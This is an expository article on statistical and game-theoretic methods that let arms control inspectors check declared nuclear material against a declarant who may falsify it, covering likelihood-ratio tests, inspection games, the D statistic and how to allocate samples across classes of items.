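# Statistical verification of declared quantities when the declarant may falsify them

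## The problem of checking a declaration that may be false

Many arms control agreements require a party to declare its holdings of items such as plutonium or missiles, and to let an inspector check the declaration by measuring. The inspector can rarely measure everything, no measurement is exact, and the party may have lied in its declaration. Working out what the inspector can still conclude requires both statistics and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on an opponent's choices.

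In an invented example, a plant keeps plutonium oxide powder in 100 containers. Its operator provides a list giving the mass of plutonium in each container, always close to 2 kg, for a total of about 200 kg. An inspector picks ten containers at random and measures them with its own instruments. For one container, the list gives 2.013 kg and the inspector measures 1.991 kg. For the next, the inspector measures slightly more than the listed amount. None of the ten measurements matches the list to the gram.

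The declarant, also called the "operator" or "inspectee" in the literature, is the party that reports the quantities. The inspector's readings are useful because they do not depend on the declarant's instruments or books. But the declared figure was also a measurement, and the difference between two imperfect measurements of the same powder contains the errors of both. The figures will therefore differ even when the declarant is honest, and the inspector has to decide whether the differences are of the kind that honest error produces.

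### Two kinds of error, and two ways to be wrong

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, distinguishes random and systematic components of measurement error in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Random error varies up or down from one measurement to the next, so it tends to cancel when the inspector averages many readings. Systematic error stays the same over a whole series of measurements, as when a scale reads 10 grams too low all day, so averaging does not reduce it.

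This distinction matters a lot once the inspector draws conclusions about the whole stock. If the declarant's and the inspector's measurements each have a random error with a standard deviation of 20 g, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 28 g, because the variances add. Averaged over ten containers and scaled up to 100, this leaves an uncertainty of about 0.9 kg in the total. If the inspector measured all 100 containers, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.3 kg. The scale that reads 10 g light makes 1 kg appear to be missing from the plant, whether the inspector measures ten containers or all of them. The inspector can look for such an error by measuring standards, which are objects whose content it already knows, and correct for what it finds, but some unknown error usually remains.

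To judge a gap between a declared and a measured value, the inspector also needs to know how large honest gaps tend to be. The IAEA estimates this from the pairs of declared and measured values collected in earlier inspections, and divides the spread in the differences between the two parties and between random and systematic error. But the declarant supplies half of each pair, so a plant with a history of sloppy figures gets a wider tolerance, which leaves more room for falsification.

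Any rule for raising an alarm can accuse an honest declarant or clear a dishonest one. The probability of the first error is the false-alarm probability, α, and the probability of the second is the miss probability, β. The detection probability is 1 − β. For a given set of measurements, reducing α increases β. Suppose the inspector measures one container and raises an alarm if the declared value exceeds the measured one by more than 66 g. If the measurement errors are normally distributed with no systematic error, an honest declarant sets off this alarm about 1% of the time, and a declarant who has removed 50 g without changing the declaration escapes it about 71% of the time. Raising the limit to 85 g reduces the false-alarm probability to roughly one in 750 but increases the miss probability to about 89%.

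The value of α also depends on whether it refers to a single container or to the whole declaration. An inspector who applies the 66 g limit separately to each of ten containers has a nearly 10% chance of accusing an honest plant at least once. From here on, α and β refer to the inspector's verdict on the whole declaration.

A plant may hold finished fuel rods and drums of waste as well as powder. A 50 g gap that would be striking in a container of powder might mean nothing in a drum that is hard to measure accurately. Inspectors therefore sort the declared items into classes (the IAEA calls each class a "stratum") of items that are similar in size and measured with the same error. A gap of a given size means about the same for any item in a class, but the inspector has to decide how much weight to give gaps in different classes and how to divide limited measuring time among the classes.

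### An opponent who knows the rules

Checking a declaration that may be false differs from quality control because the declarant can respond to the sampling plan. Both involve declared values, measurement errors, false alarms and misses. But a factory that tests ten light bulbs from every hundred may still get a good sample if it always takes the ten on top of the crate, since bulbs do not fail in response to the testing plan. If an inspector always measures the ten containers nearest the door, a declarant who has noticed will take plutonium from the back of the room.

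In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish inspection from quality control, which has no strategic adversary. They also distinguish it from search problems, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine. Such problems involve an opponent, but the submarine breaks no agreement by hiding, whereas an inspector's main purpose is to deter the other side from breaking the rules.

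In a textbook test, the statistician compares two hypotheses, each of which determines how probable any set of data would be. When the declarant may falsify, the hypothesis that the declaration is honest still determines this, at least once the inspector knows the measurement errors, but the hypothesis that it is false does not, because there are many ways to falsify. A declarant who wants 2 kg from the 100 containers can empty one of them. The inspector's ten measurements then have a 10% chance of including the empty container, and if they do, the theft is obvious. The declarant can instead take 20 g from every container. All ten measurements are then of falsified items, but the amount missing from each is smaller than the ordinary measurement scatter. Both plans remove the same total, but a test that is good at detecting one may be poor at detecting the other.

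*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the problem as both a hypothesis test and a game, because a party with something to conceal can manipulate the data. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test against any one fixed falsification, but the declarant chooses the falsification and may know the test. The inspector therefore needs a rule that works even if the declarant knows it. Secrecy helps only with the draw, which determines the ten containers the inspector will measure that day.

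Officials and political scientists have often objected to analysts assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it has signed and ratified. Avenhaus (2004) replies in *Applications of Inspection Games* that to show an inspection scheme makes honesty the declarant's best course, one has to work out what the declarant would gain by cheating, so the calculation must include a violation even if nobody expects one. This seems right, but it defends the assumption only as a tool for designing a scheme, not as an estimate of how likely any particular state is to cheat.

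### Stocks that appear on no list

The plant in the example could beat the inspector more simply by keeping a 101st container in another building and leaving it off the list. The ten measurements would then agree with the declaration as well as they would for an honest plant, and so would measurements of all 100 listed containers. The method cannot detect this because it compares each declared figure with a measured one, and an undeclared container has neither. Even within a declared stock, if the records are falsified, the only way to find material missing from a container is to measure that container, according to the IAEA. An inspector could truthfully report a 95% chance of detecting a given theft from the declared stock while an undeclared stock of any size existed elsewhere.

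The problem is older than the game-theoretic literature. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, a study by a group of American academics, imagined governments declaring their atomic warheads on the first day of a treaty, and asked how inspectors could know that there were no more elsewhere. Inspectors could check the records, since military stores carry serial numbers and leave long paper trails that are hard to forge consistently. But Melman thought a government could manage the forgery, and would not rely on records. Inspectors could also estimate past production from figures that a factory logs routinely, such as its water or electricity use. Two contributors, Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein, tried this at a plant in the American Midwest that made a precision motor-driven product. They measured the relation between inputs and output over a limited period and used it to estimate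 earlier output. The error could easily be too large for a check on stockpiled weapons, partly because the plant's productivity had been growing all along. The method would also hardly have detected the steady removal of a fixed share of the products over many years.

Melman was optimistic about inspection in general, especially of weapons tests, but concluded that the problem of validating a declared inventory of past production by materials accounting remained "substantially unsolved". The project set up teams to invent evasions, and Melman agreed with one of them that the method most likely to succeed was hiding arms before inspection was fully in place.

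Since then, treaties have added checks that do not rely on measuring declared items. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit nearly any location in a state's territory, not only the declared sites that ordinary inspections cover. Inspectors may wipe surfaces there with a cloth and look for unexplained particles of nuclear material. Such a visit can expose a hidden site if the inspectors have reason to go there. It does not change the miss probability of a test on the declared containers, because that test does not cover the hidden site.

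### From test bans to weapons treaties

Mathematical work on inspection began in earnest with Dresher (1962), *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum. Dresher considered the possibility that the inspected party had tampered with the population being sampled to make detection less likely. The inspector is allowed to examine a fixed number of items or events from a longer series, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

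von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, restates the model in a convenient form. There are *n* periods and *m* inspections, with *m* smaller than *n*. The declarant, who here declares only that it has done nothing forbidden, violates at most once and can see which periods the inspector has used. An inspection in the right period catches the violation with certainty. The inspector scores +1 for a violation it catches, −1 for one it misses and 0 if none occurs.

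Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and let *p* be the probability that the inspector uses it in the first period. A declarant who violates at once is caught with probability *p* and escapes otherwise, so the inspector's average score is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. A declarant who waits will violate in the second period only if the inspection has already been used, so the inspector's average score is −*p*. The inspector does best by making these two scores equal, which gives *p* = 1/3 and a score of −1/3. The best *p* is below 1/2 because saving the inspection deters a violation in the second period.

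For larger cases, let *s*(*n*, *m*) be the number of ways to choose at most *m* things from *n*. The probability of inspecting in the first period is *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*). With ten periods and three inspections, this is 46/176, or about 26%, again a little under the 30% that an even spread would give. After each period, the inspector recalculates using the remaining periods and inspections.

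Dresher's model covers the strategic part of the problem but leaves out measurement error, since the inspector correctly sees whatever it looks at. This omission was typical of the time. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the history into three phases. Studies in the first phase, from about 1961 to 1968, dealt mainly with a nuclear test ban and paid less attention to statistical error. The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the early work. Between 1965 and 1968, the game theorists Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked under an American government contract on the dynamics of arms control negotiations. Their papers, which Aumann later collected in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, contributed a good deal to the theory of repeated games. They deal with players who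 do not know exactly what game they are in and must learn it from what the others do.

The second phase began with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and lasted until about 1985. States without nuclear weapons now had to account for civil nuclear material, and inspectors had to compare the books with physical stocks, a practice called material accountancy. Analysts now had to treat measurement error explicitly, and they brought statistical decision theory into the inspection models. IAEA (1982), a volume of the agency's *Safeguards Technical Manual*, described the sources of error, from weighing and sampling to chemical analysis, and how they affected comparisons between the inspector's figures and the operator's.

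From 1985, research in the field focused on problems raised by weapons treaties: the agreement on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea also influenced the research. Avenhaus and colleagues describe the work of this third phase, which was still going on when they wrote, as an attempt to use game theory where the technical and political sides of verification meet.

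## How a likelihood ratio sets the threshold and the error probabilities

In the simplest version of the problem, an inspector measures one container and suspects one particular falsification. The inspector calculates *x*, the declared mass minus the measured mass. If the declarant is honest, *x* is only measurement error, which we assume is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For the plutonium containers in the invented plant, σ is about 28 g. If the declarant has removed an amount *m* and left the declaration unchanged, *x* has mean *m* and the same σ. The inspector has to decide from a single value of *x* which of the two distributions it came from.

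### From a ratio to a threshold

The likelihood ratio is how probable the data are under falsification, divided by how probable they are under honesty. For these two curves it is

L(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *m*)²/2σ²) / exp(−*x*²/2σ²) = exp(*m*(*x* − *m*/2)/σ²),

where exp is the exponential function. The exponent rises in a straight line with *x*, so the ratio rises with *x* too. It equals 1 at *x* = *m*/2, halfway between the centres of the two curves.

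Suppose the inspector suspects that 50 g is missing. The ratio then doubles with every extra 11 g of difference. The first container in the example showed a difference of 22 g, which gives a ratio of 0.83, so the result is slightly more likely if the declarant is honest than if 50 g was stolen. A difference of 66 g gives a ratio of about 13.

The ratio rises with *x*, so raising an alarm when the ratio exceeds *k* is the same as raising an alarm when *x* exceeds the threshold *s* = *m*/2 + (σ²/*m*) ln *k*. The inspector can choose the false-alarm probability α and work out *s* from that, instead of choosing *k* directly.

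Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. U is the inverse of Φ, so U(0.95) is 1.645 and U(0.99) is 2.326. An honest declarant sets off the alarm with probability 1 − Φ(*s*/σ), and setting this equal to α gives *s* = σU(1 − α). For α = 1% and σ = 28.3 g, this gives the 66 g limit used earlier.

The suspected amount *m* does not appear in this threshold. An inspector who suspects a theft of 50 g and one who suspects 500 g should use the same threshold if both accept the same false-alarm rate.

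If the declarant has in fact removed *m*, the difference exceeds *s* with probability 1 − Φ((*s* − *m*)/σ). The normal curve is symmetric, so 1 − Φ(*z*) = Φ(−*z*), and substituting for *s* gives the detection probability:

1 − β = Φ(*m*/σ − U(1 − α)).

This formula depends only on the false-alarm probability and the size of the falsification in standard deviations. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, start from it in their work on more complicated checks.

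| Falsification, *m*/σ | In the example | Detection at α = 1% | Detection at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 g | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 57 g | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | 85 g | 75% | 91% |
| 4 | 113 g | 95% | 99% |

A falsification exactly as large as the threshold has a 50% chance of detection. An inspector who accepts a 1% chance of false alarm has a 95% chance of detecting a falsification of about four standard deviations, or 112 g taken from a 2 kg container. Halving σ with better instruments would halve this amount.

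The formula also assumes that the inspector knows σ. If the true value were 35 g and the inspector used 28 g, the 66 g limit would produce false alarms about 3% of the time instead of 1%.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Many other rules have the same false-alarm probability as a threshold on *x*. For instance, an inspector could raise an alarm whenever the two figures agree to within 0.35 g, on the theory that such close agreement is suspicious. This rule would also accuse an honest declarant 1% of the time, but it would catch a removal of 50 g only 0.2% of the time, compared with 29% for the 66 g limit.

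A likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant *k*, chosen here to make the false-alarm probability equal to α. Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* the lemma that no other test with a false-alarm probability of at most α has a higher detection probability.

To prove this, let W be the set of results with a likelihood ratio above *k*, and let V be the alarm set of any rival test. Results in both sets trigger an alarm under either test, so we can set them aside. Let A be what remains of W, and B what remains of V. P₀ denotes probabilities when the declarant is honest, and P₁ denotes probabilities when it has falsified its declaration.

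- The rival has no more false alarms than W does, so P₀(B) ≤ P₀(A).
- Every result in A has a ratio above *k*, so P₁(A) ≥ *k*P₀(A).
- Every result in B has a ratio of at most *k*, so P₁(B) ≤ *k*P₀(B).

Together, these give P₁(B) ≤ *k*P₀(B) ≤ *k*P₀(A) ≤ P₁(A). Adding the probability under P₁ of the shared results to both ends shows that the rival detects the falsification no more often than W does.

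α limits the total false-alarm probability of the alarm set. Adding a result to the set raises both the false-alarm probability and the detection probability. The inspector gets the most detection within this limit by adding the results with the highest likelihood ratio first, because they add the most detection probability per unit of false-alarm probability.

A test that looks reasonable can still miss more than the best test does. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, a statistician has five observations from a normal population with a known mean and wants to know whether the standard deviation is larger than supposed. At a false-alarm probability of 1%, the best test misses a doubled standard deviation 42% of the time. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known mean, misses it 49% of the time.

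The lemma does not give the probability that a particular declarant is guilty. Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test based on probability theory could by itself provide valuable evidence about a single hypothesis. They offered their tests as rules of behaviour that would control both kinds of error if followed over many cases. Even at α = 1%, the share of accused declarants who are honest depends on how common cheating is, which α does not measure.

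### A different best test for every falsification

The lemma applies to a test of honesty against one fully specified alternative. With a single container, this restriction hardly matters because the same threshold is best against a removal of any size. But the declared figure could also be too low, for example when a state has an interest in understating how many weapons it has. Neyman and Pearson showed that no single test is best against both overstatement and understatement. An inspector who wants to guard against both can divide α equally between large positive and large negative differences. At α = 1%, this reduces the chance of detecting a falsification of three standard deviations from 75% to 66%.

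With two containers, the inspector has the same difficulty even if it knows that the declarant can only have removed material. Suppose the declarant wants 100 g in total and takes *m*₁ from the first container and *m*₂ from the second. The inspector measures both and finds differences *x*₁ and *x*₂ with independent errors. The likelihood ratio is now

exp((*m*₁*x*₁ + *m*₂*x*₂ − (*m*₁² + *m*₂²)/2)/σ²).

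The likelihood ratio rises with *m*₁*x*₁ + *m*₂*x*₂, so the best test weights each difference by the amount removed from that container and adds the results. If the declarant took everything from the first container, the inspector should ignore the second. If it took 50 g from each, the inspector should weight both equally. The best test therefore depends on the ratio of *m*₁ to *m*₂, which the declarant does not reveal.

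The next table gives the probability of detecting each of three such plans with each of three tests. All the tests have a false-alarm probability of 1%.

| Alarm if | 100 g from the first | 50 g from each | 100 g from the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| first difference exceeds 66 g | 89% | 29% | 1% |
| either difference exceeds 73 g | 83% | 38% | 83% |
| sum of differences exceeds 93 g | 57% | 57% | 57% |

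The first test is the best possible against a declarant who takes everything from the first container, but it is useless if everything comes from the second. Separate limits on the two containers work well in both cases, and an inspector who was sure the declarant would take from only one container should prefer them to testing the sum. But a declarant who knows about the separate limits can take 50 g from each container and escape detection 62% of the time.

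Neyman and Pearson saw that they needed a further principle when different alternatives have different best tests. They proposed comparing the probability of the data if the declarant is honest with the probability of the data under the alternative that fits best. They found this intuitively reasonable but were not sure it was the uniquely correct method. They were not considering an opponent who may know the test. Against such an opponent, the inspector has reason to care about the worst case in each row of the table.

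If the inspector knew how often declarants choose each plan, it could average over the plans, weighted by frequency. The lemma would then apply, because the average would be a single alternative. But the inspector usually has no record from which to estimate these frequencies, and a declarant who learned the estimate could depart from it.

### Fixing α and playing for detection

Avenhaus and Zamir split the problem in two. They first fix α and suppose that the declarant has decided to falsify by a given total. The inspector chooses any test with a false-alarm probability of at most α, and the declarant chooses how to distribute the total. The inspector's payoff is the detection probability, and the declarant loses whatever the inspector gains, so the game is zero-sum. *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, an earlier report from the International Institute for Applied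 Systems Analysis, also used the detection probability as the payoff.

A game in Konczer's *Statistical Games* (2024) illustrates why it helps to fix α first. One player secretly writes down either two zeros or a zero and a one, and the opponent looks at one digit and guesses which pair it is. In inspection terms, there are two containers, at most one of them empty, and the inspector may open one. Konczer counts both kinds of wrong guess as equally bad. The inspector's best strategy is then to open a container at random, raise an alarm if it is empty, and raise an alarm one time in three if it is full. This makes the inspector right two thirds of the time whatever the declarant does, but it also means accusing an honest declarant one time in three, which few states would accept in a treaty. With α held at 1%, the inspector would accuse an honest declarant only one time in a hundred, but would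 catch a removal only about half the time.

The solution to the game at fixed α is a saddle point, meaning a test and a falsification plan such that neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the example with two containers, the test on the sum and the plan of taking 50 g from each form such a pair.

If the inspector uses the sum of the differences, that sum has mean 100 g and standard deviation 40 g however the declarant divides the 100 g. The detection probability is therefore always Φ(100/40 − 2.326), or 57%. If the declarant takes 50 g from each container, the likelihood ratio rises with the sum, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test with the same α can detect this plan more than 57% of the time.

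The inspector will therefore detect the falsification with a probability of at least 57%, even if the declarant knows the test in advance. No test with this α can exceed 57% against the declarant's division of the 100 g, even if the inspector knows that division. Separate limits might work better against a careless declarant, but they would no longer guarantee 57%.

The guarantee applies only to the total for which the inspector solved the game. If the declarant takes 50 g in all instead of 100 g, the probability of detection is only 14%. The inspector therefore has to decide what amount it most needs to detect before it can say how good the test is.

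Avenhaus and Zamir's general result covers any number of observations with jointly normal errors, correlated or not. They state it for checks on a plant's books over successive periods, but the mathematics also applies to differences between declared and measured values. The inspector again adds up the observations, and the detection formula is the same, except that *m* is now the total falsified and σ is the standard deviation of the sum, which depends on the correlations. If half the variance of each difference in the example came from a systematic error common to both containers, σ would rise from 40 g to 49 g and the detection probability would drop from 57% to 39%. When the inspector measures only a sample and the stock contains several classes of items, the corresponding sum is the D statistic, which scales the sampled differences up to the whole declaration.

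In this result the declarant does not need to randomise. A single plan for distributing the falsification is optimal, and the declarant would lose nothing if the inspector learned it. In Konczer's game, however, both players have to randomise, because an inspector who knew which container was empty would open it.

A game with infinitely many possible tests and plans need not have a saddle point. *On saddlepoints of two-person zero-sum games with application to data verification tests* (1998) gives sufficient conditions for one. Roughly, one player's options must form a closed and bounded set, the other player must have a best reply to every randomised strategy, and the payoff must vary smoothly enough. Avenhaus and Zamir need only mild assumptions about the measurements, which normal errors satisfy.

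### Why the payoffs drop out

This game about treaty violations is solved without considering how much the declarant wants the plutonium or how severe the punishment would be, although Avenhaus and Zamir include such payoffs in their full game. Both sides get 0 if the declarant is honest and the inspector raises no alarm. An undetected falsification is worth 1 to the declarant and −1 to the inspector. If the inspector detects it, the declarant gets −*b* and the inspector gets −*a*, where *b* is positive and *a* lies between 0 and 1. The inspector would therefore rather catch a violation than miss it, but would most prefer no violation. A false alarm also gives both sides a negative payoff.

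A declarant who falsifies can expect a payoff of

−*b*(1 − β) + β = −*b* + (1 + *b*)β,

and the inspector can expect

−*a*(1 − β) − β = −*a* − (1 − *a*)β.

For any *a* and *b* in these ranges, the declarant's payoff rises with the miss probability β and the inspector's falls. A declarant who has decided to falsify will therefore choose the plan with the highest β, even if the punishment is made ten times as severe. The expected loss from false alarms depends on α, which is fixed. So neither side needs to know *a* or *b* to find its best test or plan. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook on data verification, also concludes that a fuller game that includes deterrence justifies the tests derived without deterrence.

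This argument requires the payoffs to depend only on whether the inspector detects the falsification. Avenhaus and Zamir assume that taking less than a critical amount of material neither benefits the declarant nor harms the inspector, and that taking more than this amount adds no further benefit or harm. The assumption suits plutonium better than finished warheads, because a bomb needs a minimum quantity of plutonium, whereas each additional hidden warhead may be worth having.

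The timing of detection can also make the payoffs relevant. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspections that continue over many periods. If the payoffs do not depend on when an alarm occurs or how the declarant spreads the falsification over time, again only the overall α and β matter. If the inspector prefers early detection and the declarant prefers late detection, these two probabilities are not enough to judge a test. For an indefinitely long series of inspections, they show that under certain assumptions the inspector can instead use the average number of periods before an alarm, calculated separately for an honest and a dishonest declarant.

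When the simpler assumptions hold, solving the game at each false-alarm rate α gives a curve of the highest detection probability the inspector can guarantee. For the two containers and a total of 100 g, this probability is 28% at α = 0.1%, 57% at α = 1% and 80% at α = 5%. The inspector's choice of a point on the curve depends on the payoffs, specifically how harmful a false accusation would be and how strongly the declarant is tempted to cheat.

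## Falsification that differs between classes of items

When the inspector could measure two containers equally well, it only had to add the two differences, but the items in real stocks vary in size and in how precisely they can be measured. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres (1983), in *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances*, used inventory data from the NUKEM plant in Hanau, West Germany, which made reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium. The plant held about 1,334 kg of uranium-235 in eight classes. Each of its 53 containers of uranium hexafluoride held about 7 kg, while each of its 4,498 fuel plates held less than 20 g. The random measurement error was 0.2% for a plate measured with a gamma scanner and 20% for waste and scrap.

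Inspectors sort stocks of nuclear material by accessibility, purity, similarity of content and available measurement techniques, according to Avenhaus and Canty's *Stratified Variables Sampling* (2009). Avenhaus and Canty intend the theory to apply outside nuclear plants too. For example, a check on air pollution from power plants may have to cover seven constituents, each with its own measurement method.

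A declarant can falsify most heavily in the classes with the worst measurements. But if the inspector expects this and looks mainly there, the declarant can move the falsification to the other classes. We can solve this problem exactly for class-specific falsification, in which the declarant alters every item in a class by the same amount but may choose a different amount for each class. If the declarant alters only some items in a class, other tests can perform better.

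### The best test against a known plan

For each class *i*:

- *N*ᵢ is the number of declared items, and *n*ᵢ is the number that the inspector measures.
- σᵢ is the standard deviation of the difference between the declared and measured values of one item.
- *m*ᵢ is the amount by which the declarant overstates every item.

The declarant wants to remove a total *M*, the sum of the amounts *N*ᵢ*m*ᵢ. For now, all errors are random, independent and normally distributed, and the inspector knows every σᵢ.

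The inspector uses declared values only for items it has measured itself. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, explain that this eliminates the effect of variation in the true contents. Suppose a class has 100 cans whose true contents vary with a standard deviation of 10 g. An inspector who measured ten cans perfectly and scaled up the average would have an uncertainty of about 300 g in the total, because the ten cans may not be typical of the rest. A can's true content cancels out in the difference between its declared and measured values. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 g, the uncertainty after scaling up is 32 g.

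To find the best test against a known plan, we start from the likelihood ratio for one difference *z*, which is exp(*m*ᵢ(*z* − *m*ᵢ/2)/σᵢ²), as for a single container. Because the errors are independent, the ratios for all the measured items multiply, so their exponents add. Writing *S*ᵢ for the sum of the *n*ᵢ differences in class *i*, the logarithm of the combined ratio is

Σ (*m*ᵢ/σᵢ²)*S*ᵢ − ½ Σ *n*ᵢ*m*ᵢ²/σᵢ²,

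where Σ means a sum over the classes. The second term does not depend on the data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test therefore raises an alarm when

*T* = Σ (*m*ᵢ/σᵢ²)*S*ᵢ

exceeds a threshold. A class gets a large weight if the declarant has altered its items a lot, and a small weight if they are hard to measure.

Let *q* = Σ *n*ᵢ*m*ᵢ²/σᵢ². The variance of *S*ᵢ is *n*ᵢσᵢ², so the variance of *T* is *q* whether or not the declarant is honest. The mean of *T* is 0 for an honest declarant and *q* for one who follows the plan. The plan therefore shifts *T* by √*q* standard deviations, and the detection probability is

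1 − β = Φ(√*q* − U(1 − α)).

### The declarant's best plan and the D statistic

The declarant does not have to reveal the plan, so the inspector cannot calculate these weights. But the inspector can work out which plan would be hardest to detect even if the inspector knew it. Beedgen's doctoral thesis on nuclear safeguards, *Statistische Untersuchungen zur optimalen Datenauswertungsprozedur in der internationalen Spaltstoffflußkontrolle*, takes the same approach to a related problem. It constructs the best test against each falsification that satisfies a constraint, then finds the falsification against which the best test is weakest.

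The declarant wants *q* to be as small as possible for a given *M*. A small increase in *m*ᵢ raises *q* by 2*n*ᵢ*m*ᵢ/σᵢ² times that increase, and raises *M*, the total removed, by *N*ᵢ times that increase. If *q* rose more per gram removed in one class than in another, the declarant could lower *q* without changing *M* by shifting some falsification from the first class to the second. At the minimum, *n*ᵢ*m*ᵢ/(σᵢ²*N*ᵢ) must therefore be the same in every class, so *m*ᵢ is proportional to *N*ᵢσᵢ²/*n*ᵢ. The minimum is unique because *q* is a sum of squares with positive coefficients.

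The declarant should take more from each item in a class if the class is large, the measurements are poor or the inspector measures few of its items. To write the plan in full, let

*V* = Σ *N*ᵢ²σᵢ²/*n*ᵢ.

Then *m*ᵢ = *M*(*N*ᵢσᵢ²/*n*ᵢ)/*V*, and substituting this into *q* gives *q* = *M*²/*V*.

Against this plan, the weight *m*ᵢ/σᵢ² in the best test is proportional to *N*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ, because the measurement variances cancel. The test statistic becomes

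*D* = Σ (*N*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)*S*ᵢ.

This is the *D* statistic. To calculate it, the inspector multiplies the average difference in each class by the number of items in the class and adds up the results. *D* estimates the total amount missing, and deriving it doesn't require game theory. Avenhaus and colleagues note that K. B. Stewart had proposed it earlier on heuristic grounds.

For any class-specific plan, the average difference in class *i* has mean *m*ᵢ, so the mean of *D* is Σ *N*ᵢ*m*ᵢ = *M*. The variance of *D* is *V*, which also does not depend on the plan. The inspector raises an alarm if *D* exceeds U(1 − α)√*V*, and the detection probability is

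1 − β = Φ(*M*/√*V* − U(1 − α)).

The proof that this is a saddle point follows the one for two containers. If the inspector uses the D test, the declarant cannot reduce the detection probability by dividing *M* differently between the classes, because the formula contains only the total. If the declarant uses the plan above, the D test is the likelihood-ratio test against it, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test with the same α has a higher detection probability.

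As with a single container, the threshold does not depend on the total falsified, though the detection probability does. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, works on a different way of choosing sample sizes for the IAEA but also values a detection probability that depends only on the total falsified, not on how it is divided between classes.

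This property has a disadvantage, since *M* is a net total. If the declarant moves 200 g from one class to another without changing the books, the books overstate one class and understate the other by 200 g. *D* then has mean zero, and the inspector raises an alarm no more often than for an honest declarant. This would matter if the material in one class were much easier to use in a weapon than the material in the other. To detect such a transfer, the inspector also has to test the classes separately and divide α among the tests.

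### An example with two classes

Suppose a plant has 100 cans of powder and 50 drums of scrap. The differences between declared and measured values have a standard deviation of 1 g for the cans and 4 g for the drums. The inspector measures ten of each and accepts a false-alarm probability of 5%. The declarant wants to remove 200 g in total.

The cans contribute 100² × 1²/10 = 1,000 to *V*, and the drums contribute 50² × 4²/10 = 4,000. *D* therefore has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71 g, and the inspector raises an alarm if *D* exceeds 116 g. The detection probability is Φ(200/70.7 − 1.645), or 88%.

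The declarant's best plan is to take 0.4 g from each can and 3.2 g from each drum. This takes 40 g from the cans and 160 g from the drums, although there are twice as many cans.

An inspector might instead reason that a thief trying to be inconspicuous would take the same amount, 1.33 g, from every item. The best test against that plan gives a drum's difference one sixteenth of the weight of a can's, because the variance of a drum's difference is 16 times as large. The D test gives a drum's difference half the weight of a can's. The next table compares these two tests with one that uses only the drums, all with a false-alarm probability of 5%.

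| Test | 1.33 g from every item | 0.4 g per can, 3.2 g per drum | 2 g per can, nothing from drums | 4 g per drum, nothing from cans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best against equal falsification | 99.7% | 58% | over 99.9% | 19% |
| drums only | 28% | 81% | 5% | 94% |
| D test | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The test designed for equal falsification is almost certain to detect it, but the detection probability drops to 19% if the declarant removes the same 200 g entirely from the drums. To do this, the declarant would only need to know, or correctly guess, that the inspector was paying little attention to the drums.

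The D test does nearly 12 percentage points worse than the best test against equal falsification. An inspector with good evidence about how a particular declarant cheats might reasonably reject the D test for this reason, but such evidence is hard to get.

### Dividing the measurements between classes

So far, the sample sizes have been fixed, but inspectors usually have some choice. They have a limited amount of time or money *C*, and each measurement in class *i* uses *c*ᵢ of it, so Σ *n*ᵢ*c*ᵢ ≤ *C*. The detection probability increases as *V* decreases, so the inspector should choose the sample sizes that minimize *V* = Σ *N*ᵢ²σᵢ²/*n*ᵢ.

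An additional measurement in class *i* reduces *V* by about *N*ᵢ²σᵢ²/*n*ᵢ². If the reduction per unit of cost were larger in one class than in another, the inspector could improve the test by moving some effort there. At the best division, *N*ᵢ²σᵢ²/(*n*ᵢ²*c*ᵢ) is therefore the same in every class, so *n*ᵢ is proportional to *N*ᵢσᵢ/√*c*ᵢ. The smallest possible variance is

*V* = (Σ *N*ᵢσᵢ√*c*ᵢ)²/*C*.

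When all measurements cost the same, this is the rule that survey statisticians call Neyman allocation.

In the example, *N*ᵢσᵢ is 100 for the cans and 200 for the drums. If all measurements cost the same, the inspector should divide its 20 measurements in the ratio 1 to 2, which rounds to 7 cans and 13 drums. The standard deviation of *D* falls from 71 g to 67 g, and the detection probability rises from 88% to 91%.

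This gain is small, but sampling each class in proportion to its size, which looks plausible, would do noticeably worse than either division. There are twice as many cans as drums, so the inspector would measure 13 cans and 7 drums, and the detection probability would be 80%. If measuring a drum cost four times as much as measuring a can, however, the original ten of each would be the best use of the same budget.

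The declarant's best plan depends on the sample sizes. When the inspector divides its effort optimally, the declarant's best *m*ᵢ is proportional to σᵢ√*c*ᵢ. If costs are equal, the declarant alters every item by the same number of standard deviations. In the example, this is two thirds of a standard deviation before rounding, or 0.67 g from each can and 2.67 g from each drum.

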